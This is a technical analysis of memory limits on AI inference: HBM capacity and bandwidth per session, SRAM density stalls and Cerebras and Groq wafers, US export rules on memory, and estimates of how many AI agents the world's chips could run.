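The next table shows how many 128,000-token sessions on Kimi K2.6 would fit in HBM stacks that held no model weights. Each session needs 4.5 GB. Most of the stack figures come from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and model scaling.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Time to read it all | Sessions per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
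| H100 | HBM3, 8 layers | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 20 ms | 3.6 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 24 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 30 ms | 5.3 |
| GB200 | HBM3E, 8 layers | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 24 ms | 5.3 |
| GB300 | HBM3E, 12 layers | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 36 ms | 8 |
| Rubin, earlier specification | HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 2.75 TB/s | 13 ms | 8 |
| Rubin, current specification | HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 15 ms | 8 |
| Rubin Ultra, original memory plan | HBM4E, 12 layers | 48 GB | 3.6–4.0 TB/s | 12–13 ms | 10.7 |

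The H100's time of 20 milliseconds assumes that its memory runs at the full speed of the HBM3 standard. At the bandwidth NVIDIA lists for the chip, reading all of the memory takes 24 milliseconds. The table has two rows for Rubin because NVIDIA lowered its bandwidth by 13 per cent. Nexithon Technologies attributes the reduction to the shortage, since more of the manufacturers' output can meet a slower specification.

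The read time also limits how fast a full stack can serve its sessions. Without speculative decoding, eight sessions on a GB300 stack can each get at most 28 tokens per second, and eight on a Rubin stack can each get at most 67. Rubin holds no more sessions per stack than the GB300, but can run them more than twice as fast.

The number of sessions that fit in a stack varies far more between models than between generations of memory. A 36 GB stack has room for about 57 sessions of this length on DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 316 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while one session on Llama 3.1 405B needs nearly two stacks.

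At TrendForce's average prices, the memory for one Kimi session costs $60 in 2026 and $133 in 2027. Spread over four years of constant use at 35 tokens per second, the higher price is about 3 cents per million output tokens. Even if chip designers add a large margin, this is small compared with the $20 to $40 price of leading models. The shortage therefore affects how many sessions can run more than what each one costs to serve.

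### The largest model each generation can serve

Nesov uses the read times to estimate how large a model each system can serve at a target speed of 80 tokens per second for each user, counting only memory reads. If speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass, each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds.

A model too large for one rack can be split across several, with each request passing through them in turn. Suppose that weights fill half of each rack's HBM and caches fill the other half. At each of *N* racks, a request waits while the chips read all the weights there. But only one *N*th of the requests are at that rack at any moment, so the chips read only one *N*th of its caches. If reading a rack's entire HBM takes time *T*, a full pass takes:

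pass time = *N* × *T* ÷ 2 + *T* ÷ 2 = (*N* + 1) × *T* ÷ 2

For a GB200 rack, *T* is 24 milliseconds, so two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, which is too slow. At 4 bits per weight, half the memory of two racks holds about 27 trillion weights. The table gives Nesov's limits for recent and planned systems, and the years when Nesov expects enough of each system to be in place.

| System | Year | Most units in sequence | Largest model, in weights |
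|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 2023 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server (8 chips) | 2024 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 4 | 442 trillion |

The GB300's limit is lower than the GB200's because its larger memory takes longer to read at the same bandwidth. Apart from rounding, the limit depends on a rack's bandwidth and barely on its capacity. Smaller memory stacks would therefore not reduce the size of the largest possible model, but that model would need more racks. The slower Rubin specification still allows four racks, by a small margin.

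Nesov then compares these limits with the model size that the available training compute would justify. In 2024, that size was about 4 trillion weights, more than three times what the servers of the time could run at this speed. In 2026, it is about 10 trillion, well within the limit. For 2028, Nesov expects models of up to 240 trillion weights and concludes that training compute, not memory, will then limit their size.

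These limits are generous because they assume chips reach their full rated bandwidth. In Epoch's fit to real runs of Kimi K2.5, the chips reached 30 per cent. At that rate, one GB200 rack filled with weights and caches would take about 78 milliseconds per pass and give each user about 39 tokens per second, half the target. An operator could still serve a model of 10 trillion weights on one rack at 80 tokens per second, but only with much smaller caches, and so fewer or shorter sessions. The forecast for 2028 also depends on Rubin Ultra, whose memory NVIDIA has not settled. Even if Nesov is right that memory will stop limiting model size, a very large model would still take up HBM that agents need for their contexts.

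### Bandwidth and compute

The best evidence against a worsening memory limit is that bandwidth has recently grown faster than calculation speed. Epoch AI multiplied quarterly shipments of AI chips by each chip's bandwidth and found that the total bandwidth shipped since 2022 had reached about 70 million TB per second, growing 4.1-fold a year. It estimates that calculation speed grew 3.4-fold a year. If both rates continued, the ratio of bandwidth to calculation speed would rise by about 20 per cent a year.

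The estimate of the total has a 90 per cent range of 68 to 75 million. It includes all chips shipped, whether or not they are in use, but excludes small manufacturers such as Cerebras, whose chips rely on SRAM.

At Hot Chips, Micron described the opposite trend, with compute performance tripling every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubled. Micron compared successive generations of technology, while Epoch added up everything sold. The two trends can differ because designers can put more stacks on a chip or pair an existing processor with better memory. NVIDIA did both with the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, and six stacks instead of five. Each such upgrade raises the ratio of bandwidth to compute only once, and Epoch's period includes the H200's whole rise.

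The 4.1-fold growth will be hard to sustain. AI chips already use nearly all HBM, so diverting memory from other uses can no longer add much. If shipments in 2027 contain 50 to 60 per cent more bits and HBM4 makes up half of them, the bandwidth shipped would be about 1.8 to 1.9 times the 2026 figure. If half of the HBM4 also came in 8-layer stacks, it would be 2.1 to 2.3 times the 2026 figure. Total installed bandwidth would grow somewhat faster, perhaps 2.4- to 2.7-fold, because 2026's shipments were much larger than those of earlier years.

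Growth in arithmetic capacity should slow too, since TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to rise by 54 per cent, but each new chip improves arithmetic speed at least as much as bandwidth. According to Nesov's figures, Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 and has 2.4 times the bandwidth. Compared with the GB300, Rubin improves arithmetic speed and bandwidth by about the same factor.

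Epoch's finding therefore shows that memory did not fall behind between 2022 and 2025, but not that it will keep up in 2027. The finding is also little evidence about capacity, which limits how many long sessions can run at once and grows only as fast as manufacturers add bits.

### US export rules on memory

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China by calculation speed, which still allowed chips suited to inference. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H100's 8-bit speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4 TB per second. This makes the H20 poor at training and prefill but good at decode.

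Later export rules restrict memory directly. In December 2024, the Commerce Department restricted exports of separate HBM stacks with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, but it allowed sales again later that year. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters can apply for case-by-case approval of chips that have less than 6.5 TB per second of memory bandwidth and stay under a limit on calculation speed. This includes the H200, which has 4.8 TB per second, but not the B200, which has 8.

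The January rule also caps H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales, which could allow up to 1 million chips, according to Epoch AI. If NVIDIA shipped them all, their combined memory bandwidth would be 4.8 million TB per second, about 7 per cent of Epoch's worldwide total.

Export controls on HBM have not been fully enforced. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described how companies in Asia mounted restricted HBM in packages that were legal to export, so that buyers in China could remove the stacks and reuse them.

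China's own HBM production is well behind. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, its leading DRAM maker, to begin mass production of 8-layer HBM2 in 2025. HBM2 is four versions behind HBM4, and a typical 8 GB stack would hold fewer than two of the Kimi sessions above. Huawei's partners were still producing HBM at research scale. TechInsights expects CXMT to put most of its new capacity into ordinary DRAM for now. It also estimates that the United States accounts for 97 per cent of HBM demand in 2026.

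These limits restrict how many sessions China's chips can run, but models that need less cache can recover much of the lost capacity for long contexts. With a context of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about a fortieth of the cache that Kimi K2.6 does, so even an 8 GB stack can hold the cache for about 70 sessions. The weights also take up memory, however, and older memory delivers them more slowly, so the lost bandwidth is harder to recover.

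## Cerebras wafers and the stall in on-chip memory

Some AI chips keep the weights and caches in SRAM on the processor itself instead of in HBM. This makes decode very fast and avoids the HBM shortage. The best known come from Cerebras, a Californian company that turns a whole silicon wafer into one chip, and from Groq, whose technology NVIDIA now uses. These chips hold little memory for their price, and newer manufacturing processes no longer increase that amount much.

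### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires used to read and write it. A DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor, so it is much smaller, but it is slower and its charge leaks, so the chip must keep refreshing it.

The connecting transistors in an SRAM cell must be weak enough to read the stored bit without disturbing it, but strong enough to overwrite it. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* explain that this balance is harder to keep as transistors get smaller, because random differences between them matter more. Logic circuits do not have this conflict, so designers have been able to keep shrinking them.

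The table gives the size of the densest memory cell in four generations of TSMC's manufacturing process, and how many megabits fit in a square millimetre, including the surrounding circuits. The 7 nm figures come from the industry site SemiWiki, the 5 nm density from Lammers, the 5 nm cell size and the 3 nm figures from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), and the 2 nm figures from TSMC's *Memory*.

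| Process | Cell area | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.027 µm² | 25 Mb/mm² |
| 5 nm | 0.021 µm² | 32 Mb/mm² |
| 3 nm (main version) | 0.021 µm² | about 33 Mb/mm² |
| 2 nm | 0.021 µm² | 38.1 Mb/mm² |

TSMC's SRAM cell has not shrunk since 5 nm. An early version of its 3 nm process had a cell 5 per cent smaller, but the main version went back to the 5 nm size. According to WikiChip Fuse, TSMC packed 60 to 70 per cent more transistors into a chip overall in the move from 5 nm to 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* listed a smaller cell of 0.0175 µm² for 2 nm, but TSMC's own paper gives 0.021 µm².

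The gain at 2 nm came from the circuits around the cells. LaPedus (2025) explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the new transistors leak less current, so TSMC could connect 512 cells to one wire instead of 256 and needed fewer of the circuits that serve each wire. This method cannot add much more, because a square millimetre filled only with 0.021 µm² cells would hold 47.6 megabits, just 25 per cent more than TSMC already achieves.

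### Three generations of wafers

Cerebras' first wafer, on a 16 nm process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The WSE-2, at 7 nm, had 40 GB, and the WSE-3, at 5 nm, has 44 GB. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, attribute the small last increase to the stall in SRAM scaling. But TSMC's SRAM density still rose by 28 per cent between 7 and 5 nm, enough for about 51 GB in the same area, so Cerebras' other design choices must also have limited the gain.

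The stall is clearer in the CS-4, a rack of three wafers called WSE-3 Turbo that Cerebras announced in August 2026. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that each wafer has the same 5 nm process, number of transistors and 44 GB of memory as the WSE-3. Cerebras doubled the bandwidth to 43.2 petabytes (PB) per second by giving the wafers more power and running them faster, according to a company announcement carried by AI Infra Summit (2026). Moving to 3 nm would have added almost no memory. SRAM already takes up half of the wafer's area, so adding more would mean removing arithmetic units.

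### What 44 GB can hold

The WSE-3 reads its memory at 21 PB per second, more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100, and could read all 44 GB in 2 microseconds. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion calculations per second, but Xie and colleagues note that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations. Without skipping, it performs 15.6 quadrillion per second, so its balance point is 0.74 calculations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

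The wafer removes the main reason for large batches. Even for a single session, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, so an operator gains little by making sessions wait to be batched together.

The difficulty is fitting the model in memory. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes 500 GB, which fills more than eleven wafers. Twelve wafers would hold it with 28 GB left, enough for six sessions of 128,000 tokens at 4.5 GB each. Each additional wafer adds room for nearly ten more sessions.

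Wafers also exchange data slowly, at 150 GB per second each. The machine that prints the circuits exposes the wafer in 84 identical fields, so Cerebras cannot add connections only at the edge. It would have to repeat them in every field, and most would be in the middle of the wafer, where they could not be used. Because the links are slow, the model has to run as a pipeline, in which each wafer holds a few layers and passes only a small intermediate result to the next. To keep every wafer busy, the operator needs at least as many sessions in progress as there are wafers. With six sessions on twelve wafers, at least half the wafers would be idle at any moment.

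Models with smaller caches can fit more sessions on the same wafers. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits, but its cache for a session of 128,000 tokens needs only about 0.63 GB. On 24 wafers it would have room for about 400 sessions, compared with 123 for Kimi. Xie and colleagues conclude that such small caches might make Cerebras attractive even for models with more than a trillion weights.

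### The same money spent on HBM

Xie and colleagues compare one wafer system with about $1 million worth of other hardware. The same money buys about 50 of Groq's newest chips, with 25 GB of SRAM in total, or 16 NVIDIA GPUs, with 4.6 TB of HBM in total if each has 288 GB. HBM therefore gives about a hundred times as much memory per dollar.

They also estimate that 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems, each with one WSE-3, cost as much as five GB300 racks. The next table compares the two for Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token sessions. The wafer speed is Cerebras' own May 2026 result for this model, as listed in gentic.news' *Cerebras Systems*. The GB300 has the same bandwidth as the GB200, so Epoch's calibrated efficiencies again give about 790 sessions per rack at 35 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

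| | 24 CS-3 systems | Five GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 1.06 TB | about 100 TB |
| Sessions that fit | 123 | about 21,700 |
| Sessions writing at once | 123 | about 3,950 |
| Speed of each, tokens per second | up to 981 | 35 |
| Total tokens per second | up to 121,000 | 138,000 |
| Hardware cost per writing session | $195,000 | $6,000 |

A session on the wafers costs about 32 times as much as one on the racks and runs up to 28 times as fast, so the cost per token is nearly equal. This is the best case for the wafers, because it assumes that they keep their benchmark speed with 123 long sessions running, which would take 37 per cent of their full arithmetic speed for Kimi's attention and weights. Speculative decoding would at least double the racks' output, and Cerebras' result may already include it. Xie and colleagues judge that HBM is well ahead on total throughput.

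### Deployments in 2026

OpenAI is by far the largest customer for this kind of hardware. In December 2025 it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, installed between 2026 and 2028. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark runs on Cerebras wafers. According to Xie and colleagues, the model has the same design as gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. At 4 bits each, those weights would fit on two wafers.

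NVIDIA paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hired its founder. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS reports that the resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, went into full production in August 2026 and that the cloud company Nebius was the first to commit to it (*英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速*, 2026). One rack holds up to 256 chips with 0.5 GB of SRAM each, or 128 GB in all. Kimi K2.6 would need four racks for its weights alone.

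The table lists published speeds for one user. Artificial Analysis measured the Gemma result with a context of 100,000 tokens, and the other results come from Cerebras and OpenAI. The gpt-oss figure is from 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 |
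| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras CS-3 | 981 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Ultrafast mode) | undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 |

Most of the models Cerebras offered to the public in May 2026 were small. The largest in regular service on its cloud was gpt-oss-120b, and the largest on trial had 355 billion weights. Context length was limited to 128,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues collected 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that the median input was 96,300 tokens and almost half of the requests exceeded 128,000.

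In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026), Cerebras promises that the CS-4 can serve models with over 10 trillion weights at more than 1,000 tokens per second. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion weights would fill 114 wafers, or 38 racks. The CS-4 cuts the delay between wafers from 5 to 2 microseconds, so passing through all 114 would take 0.23 milliseconds per token instead of 0.57. Generating 1,000 tokens per second allows 1 millisecond per token, so the promise is plausible, but it would take a lot of hardware and power. At the 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack that 凤凰网 reports, one replica would draw about 5 megawatts, and more if it had to hold many sessions. OpenAI's entire 750 megawatts would power about 150 of the 5-megawatt replicas.

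### Dividing the work between SRAM and HBM

The simplest way to save SRAM capacity for decode is to run prefill elsewhere. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* describes CS-4 systems that run prefill on AMD's Helios racks or Amazon's Trainium chips. Cerebras planned to ship the first CS-4 systems in the third quarter of 2026. Running prefill on separate hardware is close to ordinary practice. It frees the wafers from heavy arithmetic, but they still have to hold the weights and the cache of every session that is generating tokens.

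While a session waits, its cache can move from SRAM to the 6 TB of ordinary DRAM in the server that comes with each CS-3. If 24 wafers share a Kimi session of 128,000 tokens, each holds 0.19 GB of the cache and can load or unload it in just over a millisecond at the rated link speed. If an agent pauses for several seconds while a program runs, its cache therefore does not have to stay in SRAM. However, Xie and colleagues warn that such transfers make it harder to keep the wafers busy.

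In 2026, NVIDIA presented a finer division for the Groq chips that splits decode itself between two kinds of chip. In every layer, the model first runs attention, which reads the session's cache, and then a feed-forward step, which reads most of the weights. GPUs can run attention with the caches in HBM, and SRAM chips can run the feed-forward step with the weights in SRAM. The intermediate results must cross between the chips twice per layer, or 122 times per token for Kimi. Groq's chips suit this better than wafers because each has about 1.2 TB per second of link bandwidth, eight times as much as an entire WSE-3.

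Under this division, sessions take up no SRAM, but HBM still limits their number. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM and can read all of it in 15 milliseconds. If Kimi caches fill the rack, the weights make up only about 2 per cent of the data read, so moving them to SRAM saves almost no time. With 100 sessions of 128,000 tokens, the weights make up just over half of the data read, and moving them could nearly double the speed. The Groq chips therefore help most when an operator runs few sessions per rack. The hardware is in production, but the published Gemma result is for a model small enough to fit in a single rack's SRAM.

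### Stacking memory on logic

If SRAM cells cannot get smaller, manufacturers can stack a second layer of them. AMD has bonded extra SRAM on top of its ordinary processors since 2022, so the technique is mature. It is still only planned for AI chips, and NVIDIA intends to use it in a later Groq chip, the LP40. Semiconductor Engineering reports that stacked SRAM remains economical only for expensive chips because of packaging costs and heat.

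Stacked DRAM would add far more capacity. Cerebras plans to bond a wafer of DRAM onto its processor in the CS-6, two generations away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Manufacturers already bond wafers together, but they normally then cut them into small chips. Cerebras would have to keep the whole stack intact and working while the processor wafer gives off more than 20 kilowatts of heat. The startup d-Matrix is closer to a product. In August 2026, it presented a card at the Hot Chips conference that stacks its processor on custom DRAM and reads that memory at 100 TB per second.

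Davies and colleagues modelled the theoretical limits of these designs. Their stacked-DRAM chip has 36 GB at 30 TB per second, and their SRAM chip has 0.5 GB at 117 TB per second. SRAM gave each user the highest speed, but DRAM designs produced more tokens per dollar and per watt. Quadrupling the bandwidth of current chips with either design raised the speed per user only about threefold on Llama 3.1 405B, because chips also spend time waiting for each other's results. All four researchers worked at NVIDIA, whose main products use HBM, but their explanation applies to any manufacturer.

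### Chips with less arithmetic and slower memory

A third proposal is to accept slower chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that fast chips matter mainly when a person is waiting for the answer. An agent that works overnight needs memory capacity for its context and history more than it needs speed, so cheap DRAM and a modest processor would be enough.

NVIDIA's Vera processor, with up to 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM at 1.2 TB per second, shows the limits of this idea. After loading Kimi K2.6, it would have room for 222 sessions of 128,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as 24 wafers can hold. But reading the full memory would take 1.25 seconds per step, so each session would generate only 0.8 tokens per second. At that speed, the median reply in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, 444 tokens, would take more than nine minutes. Models that read only a small part of their cache would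 run much faster.

Chips designed only for this purpose are the least mature of the three responses. The closest established product is the H20, NVIDIA's chip for the Chinese market, but it still uses HBM. Patel and Singh consider chips that compute inside the memory the most promising near-term approach, though as an addition to GPUs rather than a replacement.

### A few fast sessions or many slow ones

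SRAM hardware suits a few very fast sessions. How much an agent gains from that speed depends on how long it waits for its tools. At 35 tokens per second, the median reply takes 12.7 seconds and the median pause after it lasts 3.8 seconds. At 981 tokens per second, the reply takes 0.45 seconds but the pause is unchanged, so the agent finishes its work less than four times as fast despite writing 28 times as fast.

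The pauses also let more agents share the wafers. If an operator could move each waiting agent's cache to DRAM without losing time, the 123 places on 24 wafers could serve about 1,170 agents in turn. This estimate ignores the processing of new input. Under the same assumptions, five GB300 racks could serve about 5,100 agents, or about 11,000 with speculative decoding. For the same money, wafers therefore support between a tenth and a quarter as many agents, each working up to four times as fast.

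Customers pay for that speed. Xie and colleagues write that 80 per cent of their firm's AI spending in April 2026 went on the fast mode of one Claude model, and that many of its engineers refused to switch to a newer model that had no fast mode. Those engineers were waiting for the results, as in Stratechery's argument, but speed can also matter when nobody is waiting, because adding slow agents does not speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. If a task divides into independent parts, HBM can run more of them for the same money.

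## Counting the AI workforce from chips and tokens

Several researchers have tried to convert the world's AI chips into a number of workers. Their estimates range from a few million to several billion, partly because some count sessions and others count human working days.

### OpenAI's 7 million worker-equivalents

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do on the tasks its models could already handle. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produces in a day by the number equivalent to one person's daily work, and got about 7 million worker-equivalents.

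Epoch estimated the daily tokens in two ways, one of which starts from hardware. OpenAI had chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models. If those chips reach 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, they perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token. At two calculations per weight, that gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

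The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and Epoch extrapolated this to 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for API customers, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 19 trillion.

| Tokens that match one person's day | Source of the conversion | Worker-equivalents |
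|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 | software tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, a factor of 750. An older method divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger.

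Epoch also compared its 19 trillion tokens with the 35 trillion a day that Google reported. This check is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch wrote in 2026, Google's total very likely includes input tokens. If Google processed eight input tokens for each output token, it would have generated only about 4 trillion output tokens a day.

In a note, Epoch acknowledges that memory bandwidth usually limits decode at long contexts and that it did not model bandwidth directly. Memory affects the hardware method only through the assumed 5 to 30 per cent. The usage method avoids this problem because the tokens OpenAI served already reflect the limits of its chips. But most of those tokens came from chats. The same chips would produce fewer tokens for agents with long histories, so 7 million is probably too high for a workforce of such agents.

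The hardware figure is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with about half used for inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives this from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Scaling the estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents in proportion gives about 13 million. OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

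### From worldwide tokens to sessions

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its calculation for Kimi K2.6 to estimate how many tokens per second NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce if they all ran that model. NVIDIA had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, and together they hold about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The session counts in the table are Epoch's totals divided by 35 tokens per second, and the worker-equivalents come from applying the October 2025 conversions to a full day's output.

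| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Sessions | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 216 million to 7.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 million to 2.2 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 5 million to 180 million |

A session that writes at 35 tokens per second for 24 hours produces 3 million tokens, the work of 0.4 to 12.6 people. Even that range may be too narrow. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum essay, originally assumed 140 million tokens for an eight-hour day's work, then cut this to about 10 million after its author saw data on real agents. At the essay's average price of about $1 per million tokens, most of these must be cheap cached input. If output made up the same share as in the median request in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, it would be only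 about 31,000 of the 10 million tokens, an eighth of Epoch's lowest conversion, and the same chips would replace far more people.

The session counts depend on several other assumptions, including the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second. Doubling that speed would cut the number of sessions by at least half, and by more than half at long contexts, because each step still has to read the weights.

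The figure of 14 million also assumes fresh inputs. Coding agents mostly use stored caches, which allow up to about 790 sessions per GB200 rack, or 38 million across 48,000 racks. Speculative decoding would raise that to between 80 and 115 million.

The estimate of 570 million, by contrast, is probably much too high. SemiAnalysis measured a GB200 rack at one eleventh of Epoch's rate on requests of this length, which would leave about 50 million sessions. The middle estimate has better support. Epoch's total for 25,000-token inputs works out to about 3,600 sessions per rack, and a GB300 rack supported about 4,100 agents in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, where inputs averaged 27,000 tokens. The match is partly luck, because that benchmark used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reused stored caches. These corrections narrow the range of the three estimates from 14 to 570 million sessions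 to about 40 to 170 million.

Epoch also assumes that every rack serves users around the clock, which raises its estimate, because developers use much of their hardware for research and training. Leaving out 60 per cent of the world's computing power lowers the estimate, but older chips would add fewer agents than their share of computing power suggests. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 chip served 57.5 agents in the benchmark and an H200 only 1.4.

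A lower, independent estimate comes from *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026. It assumes that 3.6 million H200-equivalents run inference, that each group of eight generates 3,000 tokens per second, and that half of this capacity stays in reserve. The other half supports 6.8 million "digital employees" at 100 tokens per second each, or about 19 million sessions at 35 tokens per second. The estimate gives each employee hardware for the whole week, although the post describes them as working 40 hours. If they shared hardware in shifts, the same chips could support up to 4.2 times as many, or about 29 million.

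### An estimate from memory shipments

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) links memory to the number of agents most directly. It takes projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027, calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build with that memory, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. It counts one session that never stops as one agent.

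For today's most capable models, the result equals the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 to 167 million agents running around the clock, since a week has 168 hours and a working week has 40. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would match the working hours of 8 billion employees.

If Li and Bye used the benchmark's figure of 57.5 agents per chip for DeepSeek, their forecast implies about 33 million chips, each running between one and five agents on the most capable models. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.6 with fresh 128,000-token inputs comes to about four agents per chip. The choice of model would therefore change the number of agents that fit in the same memory by a factor of 11 to 57.

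These totals are for hardware that manufacturers could produce by the end of 2027, and Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could delay its use. Comparing hours also doesn't measure how much an agent achieves per hour. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes about a million tokens in eight hours, near the low end of Epoch's conversion from software tasks.

### Agents that are waiting

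An agent that is waiting for a program or a person needs no memory bandwidth or calculation, so more agents can exist than there are sessions writing:

agents per writing session = (writing time + waiting time) ÷ writing time

In SemiAnalysis' coding data, the median reply takes 12.7 seconds and the median pause lasts 3.84 seconds, so the ratio is only 1.3. It is much higher when agents wait for people. If an agent writes 100 such replies and then waits eight hours for someone to review its work, it writes for 21 minutes out of about eight and a half hours, so 24 of these agents can take turns in the place of one that writes continuously.

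Even heavy users keep few agents busy all day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Sixty hours equals two and a half agents running around the clock, although they may have had many more open.

Parked agents need storage, but very little of it has to be HBM. A typical coding agent on Kimi K2.6 builds up a 5 GB cache. One 30.72 TB Micron drive could hold about 6,100 of these caches and load one in about 0.2 seconds. If 24 agents shared each of the 14 million places in Epoch's long-context estimate, there would be about 340 million agents. Their caches would fill about 56,000 drives, or about 1.2 for each of the 48,000 racks. An operator could also delete an agent's cache, keep only the text (less than a megabyte), and process it again when the agent resumes.

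Storage therefore puts almost no limit on how many agents can exist, but the number that can generate text at once is limited. If all 340 million resumed together, most would have to queue.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem provides a real agent count to compare with these estimates. In September 2026, its agents solved this long-open mathematics problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

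The agents ran on an unreleased model and could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem. It later used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups. It also moved agents from other problems once the system had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Solving that question took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

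The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That averages 410,000 tokens per second over 88 hours, or 41 per second for each of 10,000 agents. This is a normal speed for a commercial model, so the agents probably spent most of their time writing. The average is uncertain because the number of agents changed during the work, and the total may include tokens from groups that did not find the proof.

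Each agent would have written about 13 million tokens, far more than the roughly one million that OpenAI's public models can hold in context. Unless the internal model accepts much longer contexts, the agents must have restarted or shortened theirs many times. By Epoch's conversions, the 130 billion tokens equal 16,000 to 540,000 human working days.

OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it resembled Kimi K2.6, the number of GB200 racks needed for 410,000 tokens per second would depend mainly on the agents' contexts:

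| Workload | Racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000-token inputs, Epoch's estimate | 1 |
| 8,000-token inputs, SemiAnalysis' measured rate | 11 |
| 25,000-token inputs, Epoch's estimate | 3 to 4 |
| 128,000-token inputs from stored caches, with speculative decoding | 5 to 7 |
| 128,000-token inputs from stored caches, without speculative decoding | 16 |
| 128,000-token inputs processed afresh, Epoch's estimate | 39 |

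These agents probably worked most like the case with long contexts and stored caches, which suggests between 5 and 16 racks. Epoch's documentation lists a GB200 chip as 2.53 H100-equivalents. At that rate, even 39 racks would be about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

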